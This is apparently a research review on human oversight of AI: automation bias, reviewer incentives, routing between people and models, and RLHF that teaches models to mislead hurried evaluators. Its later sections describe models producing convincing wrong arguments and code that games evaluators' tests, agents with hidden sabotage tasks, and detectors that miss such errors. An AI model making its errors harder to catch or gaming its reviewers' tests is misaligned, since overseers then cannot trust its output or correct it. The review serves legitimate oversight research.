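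In the same report, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. In the programming experiment, skill helped people find defects that a test could reveal. The specialists in the trial had no test that could show they had chosen wrongly, so they had less opportunity to use their expertise to catch mistakes. But with only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

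Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to agents still make the decisions that matter. If the agent settles most of those decisions, a second expert who works with the same agent provides a weaker check than the number of signatures suggests. For example, two analysts may choose the same method because their agents both favoured it.

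### Giving AI too little weight and still deferring

Other evidence seems to point in the opposite direction. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models. The help raised participants' accuracy by 21 percentage points. But they gave the AI's information only about a quarter as much weight as they should have, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, would have been more accurate on its own.

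Kong and colleagues describe a person as adding up evidence from their own knowledge and from the AI, then choosing whichever answer the total favours. Suppose someone thinks answer A is 70% likely, while the AI's evidence favours B by nine to one and doesn't overlap with theirs. If they combined the two correctly, they would conclude that B is 79% likely. But Kong and colleagues estimate that people give the AI's evidence much less weight than that. The nine to one then counts as less than two to one, so the person stays with A.

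A person who thinks both answers are equally likely will follow the AI if they give it any weight at all, because they have no evidence of their own to outweigh it. People can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still defer to it almost completely on the cases they find hardest. This may explain why the same kind of person can look stubborn in one experiment and compliant in another.

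In some cases that are hard for people, a misleading clue makes most of them confident and wrong. If the AI is right but people give its answer too little weight, it won't change their minds. If the same clue has misled the AI, its agreement will look like independent support. Kong and colleagues show that people who count shared evidence twice in this way can become less accurate as the AI gets more capable. Trusting the AI less protects them in that situation, so increasing their trust won't always help.

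Kong and colleagues estimated how much people relied on the AI's information overall, so their results don't show how many of the AI's errors people caught. A person who gives too little weight to everything the AI says will reject some wrong answers along with many right ones.

### Rare errors and the reward for finding them

Reviewers also need an incentive to look for errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied how that incentive changes as AI systems improve. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises their conclusion that an organisation has to pay people more to stay vigilant as errors become rarer.

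A simple example shows why. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final answer turns out to be right. Checking a case carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and careful checking catches half of the AI's errors, while a reviewer who doesn't check catches none. Checking is worth the effort if

bonus × AI error rate × catch rate is greater than $1

If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, checking raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points, so the bonus must be more than $20. If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, the bonus must be more than $200. The organisation would have to pay that bonus on more than 99% of cases, and a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would collect almost as much as a careful one.

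The same formula includes the catch rate, so hard cases make the problem worse. If careful checking finds only a tenth of the errors and the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, the bonus has to exceed $1,000. A reviewer may therefore put the least effort into the cases where errors are rare and hard to see, and that may be a sensible choice.

Paying for each error caught would be far cheaper. If 1% of cases have errors and reviewers catch half of them, a reward of $200 per catch would cost an average of $1 per case. But reviewers will earn money by rejecting right answers unless someone confirms that the rejected answers were wrong, and that confirmation is missing on human-hard cases.

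Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may rationally delay using a better AI system, rely on it without human checks, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. They also find an advantage in AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, because people then know where to look. The jointly trained model in Wilder and colleagues' experiment was somewhat like this, since its errors shifted to cases that pathologists judged almost perfectly. If a router sends those cases to people, reviewers are left with a much less helpful mixture of many right answers and a few errors scattered among cases they can't judge.

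*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's over-reliance on AI to rewards that give them no reason to think for themselves. In its experiments, bonuses aimed at the cases where human effort was most useful improved the joint performance of people and AI. The bonuses also made the work more demanding, so people completed fewer tasks, and some relied on the AI less even when it clearly outperformed them.

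Recent failures, as well as money, may affect how much attention reviewers pay. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a single success was enough to make people relax, and a system that is right 99% of the time would produce long runs of successes.

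Reviewers may pay more attention to hard cases because of what they believe about AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people expect AI to struggle with the same things people do. Reviewers who believed this would check the cases that are hard for people more closely, and might catch a larger share of the mistakes in them. They would also be less alert on easy cases, where AI systems have sometimes made mistakes no person would, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Misjudging AI's abilities matters because, as *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues, people's beliefs about those abilities influence how much effort they make, and therefore whether a better AI produces a better team.

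### Making hard cases easier to check

The evidence is mixed on whether making inspection easier improves results, though that is the obvious remedy if inspection can succeed where comparison fails. Cachon supports it in Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, saying that anything that makes checking quicker or simpler will improve results.

One promising approach is to have a second AI argue against the first. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which judges did better after a debate between two models than after hearing from a single model, called a consultant. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so judges who always believed it would have scored only 50%, which is easy to beat. In one of the experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

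In ordinary use, an AI system argues for its own answer, which is usually right. Any method of oversight therefore has to beat the high score people would get by always believing it. When they wrote their paper, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method had done better than judges who were simply shown a leading model's answer. One encouraging result from their own study is that seeing arguments for both sides helped people when the model was wrong. That could be worthwhile even with no gain in overall accuracy, if errors do much more harm than unnecessary doubts.

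More explanation from the same source can make review worse, as it seems to have done for the raters in Shi and colleagues' study who saw Sonnet's reasons for its answers. Evidence that reviewers can test is more helpful. After missing one of Claude's errors, some of the people Anthropic interviewed started having Claude quote its source before making a recommendation, or started approving each step of a long task separately. These are sensible ways to expose a false quotation or an early mistake, but the interviews don't show how many more errors people caught, and a quotation doesn't help reviewers find a source that Claude left out.

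Automatic checks have a similar limit. In the programming experiment, people readily noticed defects that made the check fail. When the check passed, some took this as proof that the code was correct, even though they had been warned that a pass didn't prove it. As Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, a display that listed the requirements the check had not tested would have been more useful. For the billing task, it could have shown that no test included a refund. A beginner who couldn't have written the function could still enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero.

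## Tests of combined human and AI judgement on oversight tasks

People often miss an AI's mistakes when they check its answers, so some researchers have instead collected human and AI judgements separately and used whichever seemed more reliable. Rishub Jain, who researches human oversight of AI, helped lead three linked studies of this approach, on tasks that included checking facts and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Combining the judgements clearly helped in the first study, but the later two found little or no gain.

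### Fact-checking with evidence but no verdict

The earliest study is the fact-checking experiment from the opening section, in which Jain and colleagues sent a sentence to human raters only if a model's confidence in its verdict was 0.62 or lower. The model was a version of Google's Gemini trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and reach a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict. Three raters trained in fact-checking decided the correct answers by majority vote.

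Ordinary raters recruited online were right on 80.6% of the sentences by majority vote, compared with 87.7% for the model. On the 280 sentences where the model was unsure, the raters were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Giving the raters those sentences raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%, significantly better than the model alone.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help on the sentences where the model had low confidence. Only one kind, which showed raters the model's search results and chosen quotations without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy overall. When the model's verdict was right, this help raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

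Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Leaving out the verdict therefore seems to have avoided automation bias. But nearly all the benefit came on sentences the model had judged correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that the quotations helped raters catch more of the model's mistakes.

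With the quotations, raters' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations made no measurable difference. Showing those raters everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

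None of this help could correct the roughly 125 mistakes the model made confidently, because the router did not send those sentences to people. Unaided raters made roughly 80 mistakes on the 280 sentences they received, so about 60% of the system's remaining mistakes were on sentences no rater had been asked to check. With the quotations, raters made only about 43 mistakes, and that share rose to about three quarters. Sending people every sentence would not have solved this, because their overall results imply that they would have made about 290 mistakes on the sentences the model kept, compared with the model's 125.

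### Harder tasks and a smaller gain

Xu and colleagues tested whether the result held on other tasks. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long reading passages and deception by AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 people recruited online answered them without help from the study's model. The model was almost perfect on one set of 300 factual questions, so they left it out of the routing tests. They tuned their routers on 634 of the other items and tested them on the remaining 952.

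The model was right on 68.9% of the test items and people on 49.9%. The best methods for routing items between them reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, better than the model alone. The study was far too small to establish an effect of that size. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy only to about 78%.

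Comparing the two studies helps explain why routing worked so much better for fact-checking. The table's "model unsure" columns cover the 280 sentences in Jain and colleagues' study and the 122 test items in Xu and colleagues' study that had unusually low confidence.

| | Fact-checking, all sentences | Fact-checking, model unsure | Mixed tasks, all test items | Mixed tasks, model unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
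| Model's accuracy | 87.7% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| People's accuracy (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% | 49.9% | 35.2% |

In fact-checking, sentences on which the model had low confidence were much harder for it but only somewhat harder for people. On the mixed tasks, low-confidence items were hard for both, and people did no better on them than the model. Routing such items to people can therefore do little to improve accuracy, however well the router detects low confidence.

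Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the items where the model's confidence was low. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, but most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model's main answer was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, and the latter increase was not statistically significant.

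In the other kind of help, the model split each item into smaller questions, asked people to answer the ones it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked fairly well on questions that required several separate facts, but on deception it got all 17 of the low-confidence test items wrong.

One of the deception items was a conversation in which an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model generated ten questions from the conversation, all about gardening. None were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered all ten correctly without considering the deception they were supposed to detect.

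### Where people and models are both wrong

The third and largest study, by Shi and colleagues, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. At least three people judged each item unaided, and at least three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. Some items were factual questions or logic puzzles. For others, people judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or whether an AI system's message was deceptive. Shi and colleagues treated the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

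They measured how people and a model could complement each other with two quantities:

- **Opportunity** is the share of items on which people are right and the model is wrong.
- **Risk** is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right.

If a router always picked a right answer when either the person or the model had one, its accuracy would equal the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. Its gain over the better of the two would equal the smaller of opportunity and risk. If people corrected many of a model's errors but were never wrong where it was right, the risk would be zero, and the router would be no more accurate than people deciding every case themselves.

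For Sonnet, the Anthropic model in the study, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items and unaided people on 62.5%, so perfect routing would have been right on 78.0%. From these figures we can calculate how often both were wrong, and how often both would have been wrong if their errors were independent.

| Outcome | Actual share of items | Share if errors were independent |
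|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 13.0% |

Every row differs by nine percentage points, which is the covariance between the two parties' errors. The overlap in errors cuts the opportunity from 21.7% to 12.7% and raises the share of items on which neither party has the right answer.

On the same figures, a reviewer who answered every item unaided, compared the answers with Sonnet's and always settled disagreements correctly would still leave errors on 22.0% of items, or nearly two thirds of all Sonnet's errors. Multiplying Sonnet's average error rate by people's, which ignores the overlap in their errors, would predict 13.0%. The difference means that errors and catches would have a covariance of minus nine percentage points in the identity from the earlier section.

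The mix of easy and hard datasets seems to explain little of the overlap between people's errors and Sonnet's. Such a mix can create some overlap. If both do badly on logic puzzles and well on robot safety, their errors will overlap even if one failing a puzzle doesn't make the other more likely to fail it. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, both were wrong on about 21%. If their errors were independent across the whole test set, that figure would be about 12%, and allowing each dataset its own error rates raises it only to about 13%.

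Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the rest. Shi and colleagues allowed up to 10% of a dataset's reference answers to be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, people and Sonnet can both give the right answer and be marked as mistaken.

The 22% also doesn't measure how well people review AI answers, because unaided raters never saw Sonnet's answers. On the factual questions and puzzles, people gave their own answers. The deception and robot-safety tasks look more like oversight, since people were judging the behaviour of an AI system. But the AI errors in the table are the mistakes Sonnet made when judging the same behaviour, and people were not checking Sonnet's judgements.

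The error rates and the overlap should not be taken as typical of AI systems in use. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model they used for screening scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. They rejected several tests of dangerous behaviour because models already scored around 95%. This was a sensible way to study complementarity, but the chosen tasks offer more room to gain from combining human and AI judgement than an average task would.

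### Assistance that reduced corrections

The two assisted parts of the study are closer to review. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. In the other, Google's Gemini split each item into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. Raters could change its answers. On one dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters there were mostly checking its work.

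The next table separates the items each model got right from those it got wrong when answering alone.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong, assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| People's overall accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
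| People's overall accuracy, assisted | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Sonnet was right on about 65% of items. Accuracy rose 7.3 points on those items, which added 4.8 points overall, but fell 16.1 points on the other 35%, which took away 5.6. With Gemini, the gains were somewhat larger than the losses, so assisted people scored higher on average even though they corrected far fewer of its errors.

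Assistance also increased the share of items that people and Sonnet both got wrong, from 22.0% when people worked unaided to about 27.6% when they saw Sonnet's candidates. If an organisation wants human judgements because they differ from the model's, help that raises average accuracy can still make those judgements less useful.

One conversation in the study shows how this can happen. A user asked an AI system about eating disorders in "my demographic", and the system answered as if the user were male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the system replied that it had no information. This reply was deceptive according to the answer key, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the reply was truthful. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers accepted that one, although the correct one was also on the list.

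Raters saw the candidate answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so they can't have been following its ranking. Even so, they rarely chose the right answer when Sonnet preferred a wrong one. In these cases, among raters who picked one of the listed answers, only 11% chose the right one on the deception dataset containing this conversation, and 16% did on a dataset that asked which of two replies a user had preferred. Presumably the explanation for the wrong answer was convincing, or the features of the item that misled Sonnet misled people too.

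The results on robot safety are the most worrying for oversight. People correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans unaided, but 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. With assistance, they also accepted more of the safe plans. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for a robot to do something dangerous than to refuse something harmless.

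These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the unaided and assisted conditions as separate online studies, and it isn't clear from their records whether people were randomly assigned. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements on robot safety, while 43 answered Gemini's smaller questions. If the unaided group was unusually careful, assistance would look worse than it is.

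The software that read people's answers to the cultural questions at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of those given with Gemini's help. Correcting this removed most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on these questions. The figures above use the corrected data.

The model errors in the table come from separate runs of Sonnet and Gemini, not from the advice each rater saw. On two of the eight datasets, those runs could search the web but the assistants could not. So raters may have seen advice that was worse than the model's recorded answer, or wrong in a different way. Still, the pattern is similar for two models and two kinds of help, and it agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that seeing a verdict and the reasons for it made raters worse when the verdict was wrong.

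### Why confidence misses the errors

A router can assign cases well only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, so a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about a quarter of the time. Gemini's stated confidence scored 0.68, and the level of agreement among human raters scored 0.64.

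Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a router find wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If its confidence is 70% on every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the router has no way to separate the 300 wrong answers from the rest. If its confidence is instead 95% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold between 90% and 95% would catch every error. The usual recalibration methods adjust the confidence numbers but leave their order almost unchanged, so they can't add information that the original numbers lacked.

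Xu and colleagues ran into this problem on 306 deception items. They tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, including recalibrated versions, and all of them scored close to 0.5. The best methods had scored about 0.8 on 191 items drawn from eight datasets, but that score may overstate how well they work. Shi and colleagues point out that confidence can score well on a mixture of datasets just by being lower on the difficult ones, without identifying which answers within a dataset are wrong.

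A problem with the answer key may partly explain the lower score. In one set of transcripts, an AI agent had a hidden harmful task alongside its ordinary work. Xu and colleagues counted the agent as deceptive only if it completed the hidden task, so a model that confidently flagged a failed attempt at sabotage would count as confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used transcripts from the same source, describe one that did contain the data theft the model had reported, although the model's verdict was wrong according to the answer key.

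Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal an error that it makes every time. On the same kind of transcript, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the same answer in all five attempts on 62% of items. Agreement between its attempts predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.56. An estimator that Shi and colleagues trained for this purpose did somewhat better, at 0.67.

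Shi and colleagues could count the corrections lost in this way on the robot-safety test items. One of their routers compared how consistently the model and the human raters had answered, and chose the model if they tied. Unanimous wrong answers from the model led the router to discard 39 correct human judgements on unsafe tasks with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini. People had already judged every item in this experiment, but a system that asked them only when the model was unsure would not have collected those judgements.

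Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each one, they chose the routing rule that worked best on the test items, which should make the results look better than they would in practice. The combinations still averaged 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever did better. This comparison is demanding because it assumes that someone already knows whether people or the model will do better on each dataset.

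A simple rule produced a small gain across all the test items. It chose between Sonnet and unaided people according to which had answered more consistently, and it raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect choices between the two would have reached 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

A router can also learn never to ask people. Shi and colleagues trained one router to predict when people and Gemini would each be right. It chose Gemini on every test item, so it missed all 418 items on which unaided people could have corrected Gemini. Always using the more accurate party may be the most accurate policy when the signal is too weak to distinguish cases where people would help from cases where they would do harm, so this result doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the training.

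### How much of the opportunity is usable

Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that complementarity is feasible and worth pursuing, because perfect routing between people and Sonnet would have beaten Sonnet alone by almost 13 points. They also found that people were better partners for a model than a second model was. On the test items, people's errors correlated with a model's at about 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1% with people and Sonnet, 78.1% with people and Gemini, and 74.9% with the two models. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model.

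In this view, the difficulty is in using what people know. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) describes a similar gap, in which people who make decisions with AI advice routinely fail to achieve the possible gains even when a model provides useful information.

However, the opportunity includes lucky guesses. On the dataset about deceptive messages, unaided people were right on 46.9% of test items and Sonnet on 46.6%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on about 15% of items. A coin toss would have done so on about 27%, half of the 53% that Sonnet got wrong. A perfect router benefits from lucky guesses because it always selects the right answer when either the person or Sonnet gives it, but a real router has no way to distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on knowledge.

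Guessing also weakens the comparison with a second model. Random mistakes overlap less with anyone else's mistakes, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that people know things that Gemini doesn't. It would be better to test whether a new group of raters corrects the same errors.

On other tasks, people clearly did better than chance. They were right on 84.7% of the robot-safety test items, compared with 78.3% for Sonnet. Among the simpler robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused. A router might learn to use these consistent differences.

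On the questions about different cultures, another useful signal was how many statements Sonnet marked true. Each question listed several statements, which people and Sonnet each marked true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people won 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet won 23. When it marked exactly one true, Sonnet won 133 and people won 20. A router could use this pattern without knowing how confident Sonnet was. However, the pattern probably depends on the test's design, since 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true statement. Shi and colleagues also found it by looking through the results.

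An earlier attempt to turn such patterns into rules shows why they need testing on new data. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were good at noticing social manipulation, such as an AI system steering a conversation to obtain someone's email address, while the model was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote these and other patterns into instructions for a language model, which read each new item and chose whether a person or an AI model should answer it. This method was about five points more accurate than the AI model alone on deceptive messages, but about seven points less accurate on the cultural questions. Averaged over the eight datasets, it was about one point less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

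## Training on judgements from people who cannot check the answer

In the experiments on combining human and AI judgements, each mistake a person made affected only one item. When developers train a model on people's judgements, such mistakes also affect which errors the training removes, because reviewers can only penalise the errors they notice.

### Three quantities to minimise

All errors, E[e], are the sum of surviving errors, E[e × (1 − d)], and detected errors, E[e × d].

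A developer should want to minimise the errors that reviewers miss if reviewers will check every answer before anyone uses it, and all errors if nobody will check. Either goal requires the true answer for each training case. Reviewers' feedback reveals only the errors they detect, so a developer who trains a model to avoid rejection is minimising detected errors instead.

The next table shows how much each quantity falls when training removes ten errors. It uses the catch rates from the 1,000-case example, which are 90% on easy cases and 30% on hard ones.

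| Quantity | Ten fewer errors on easy cases | Ten fewer errors on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 10 | 10 |
| Surviving errors | 1 | 7 |
| Detected errors | 9 | 3 |

Removing the hard errors reduces surviving errors seven times as much as removing the easy ones, but reduces detected errors only a third as much. In general, a small reduction in e(x) lowers total, surviving and detected errors in proportion to 1, 1 − d(x) and d(x), respectively. Training on feedback therefore puts the least pressure on the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

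Training on reviewers' judgements can make a model worse if reducing some errors increases others. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. A model makes 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and a change in training would remove 10 of the easy errors but add 20 hard ones. The errors reviewers catch would fall from 39 to 36, so training on their feedback would favour the change. But total errors would rise from 50 to 60, and the errors reviewers miss would rise from 11 to 24.

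Complementary training on true labels has the opposite effect. Wilder and colleagues used a loss that penalised mistakes most heavily where a person would share them, and this came close to minimising the errors that survive human review. It did so only because an expert's unhurried readings supplied the true labels, so the result doesn't carry over to a model trained only on the approval of ordinary reviewers.

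### Why a larger model doesn't solve the problem

A model that can do well on every case doesn't have to trade errors, and if reviewers never rejected right answers, it could avoid rejection by always being right. But reviewers do reject some right answers. If f(x) is the probability that they reject a right answer on case x, then

probability of rejection = e × d + (1 − e) × f = f + e × (d − f)

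Reducing errors lowers this probability only if d is greater than f. If the two are equal, the feedback contains no information about which answers are right, and if f is greater, the feedback rewards the model for being wrong.

If a harmless shadow on a type of scan looks like a tumour to most people, reviewers might reject the correct answer, "clear", 60% of the time and the wrong answer, "cancer", 30% of the time. A very flexible model trained on enough of this feedback would learn to answer "cancer" for every such scan. More feedback of the same kind would only make the mistake more consistent.

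A model can reduce rejections by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to catch. If reviewers never reject right answers, halving the share of errors they catch reduces rejections as much as halving the error rate, so both earn the same reward.

Training can teach a model to mislead reviewers without any intent to deceive. A model's answers vary, and training makes the features that earned approval more common. If a confident tone or a tidy explanation helps wrong answers win approval, the model will use it more often, even if nothing in the model represents that the answer is wrong.

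### Wrong labels and missing labels

People often mislabel human-hard cases, and collecting several labels for each case may not help, because averaging removes random mistakes but reinforces those that most people share. For example, if each person has a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and they err independently, the majority of three people will be right 35% of the time and the majority of nine only 27%.

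Labels can also depend on who supplies them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data and found that the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdicts were right. Developers may not know how much the choice of annotators affects their own data. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on learning from human feedback, most of which did not report in their methods how often annotators agreed.

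Routing creates a different problem, because people stop labelling the cases it gives to the AI system. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get labelled. Suppose a hospital's router gives an AI system 2,000 hard slides a year, and the system misreads 2% of them. The hospital then buys a new scanner, which raises the error rate on those slides to 20%. The system now makes 400 mistakes a year instead of 40, but all the pathologists' new labels are for other slides. Retraining on those labels may do nothing to correct the mistakes. If developers use the system's own answers as the missing labels, they will label the 400 mistakes as correct.

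Developers can often correct for uneven sampling by giving scarce cases more weight. If pathologists read one in every 50 hard slides, for example, each slide they read could count 50 times. Weighting can't help if they read no hard slides at all. Saketos and colleagues' remedy for a similar problem is to keep sending cases to experts for longer, but it relies on the experts always being right. Ordinary reviewers could label a sample of human-hard cases, but many of their labels would be wrong.

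### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

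Having people rate every answer during training would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the story questions, they used reward models, which learn to predict human judgements. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and a more general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

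People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions in each task, from before and after this training. The 35 people who judged story answers could read the story and had three minutes for each answer. The ten who judged programs were students with Python experience, and they had ten minutes for each program and could run the code.

| | Stories, specialised reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
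|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers not approved, before training | 59.0% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers not approved, after training | 34.9% | 29.8% | 52.1% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the increase in approval did not reflect better accuracy. The last two rows are close to a catch rate and cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its programs were harder to read. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find.

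Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' tendency to approve wrong answers grew much less than with the substitute rewards. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to separating the effect of the reward from that of further training.

They also tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect bad behaviour. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance here. A detector built to find deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that training has unintentionally made convincing.

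### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the story task. The software cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. In their reruns, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

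They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both models. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose.

The first team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the story from the specialised reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the paper had not described these choices, and many readers took it as evidence about ordinary RLHF, though it is weak evidence for that.

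The two sets of results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Without the story, a reward model can reject wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones, so d is close to f and training barely favours accuracy. With the story, accuracy improves. It is still uncertain how often training then makes wrong answers more convincing to people, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

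The programming result is also more reliable than the story results. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

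### Supervision by a weaker model

Researchers can also use a weaker AI model to stand in for supervisors who can't check everything. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models usually became more accurate than their supervisors, though less accurate than when trained on true labels. This gives some reason for optimism, since a model evidently doesn't have to copy every mistake in its labels.

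*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined where a strong model makes errors when it learns from a weak model's labels. The task was to pick the more harmless of two replies, and the weak model labelled 4,000 pairs for the strong model to learn from. The researchers then added a competing aim, either a direct reward for harmful choices or training on helpfulness. This caused the strong model to get some answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

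A case counted as "known" to a model if, after training on true labels, the model gave the right answer at least 75% confidence. The "deception score" is the share of the lost answers that fell on cases known to the strong model but not to the weak one. In the first set of experiments, the scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model, GPT-2-Base. The score rose as the gap between the models widened.

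A positive score doesn't by itself show that errors have concentrated in cases the supervisor doesn't know. If only the strong model knows 30% of all cases, losing answers at random would produce a score of 0.3. Yang and colleagues partly address this by showing, for one weak model, that the score grew faster than this group of cases as the strong models improved.

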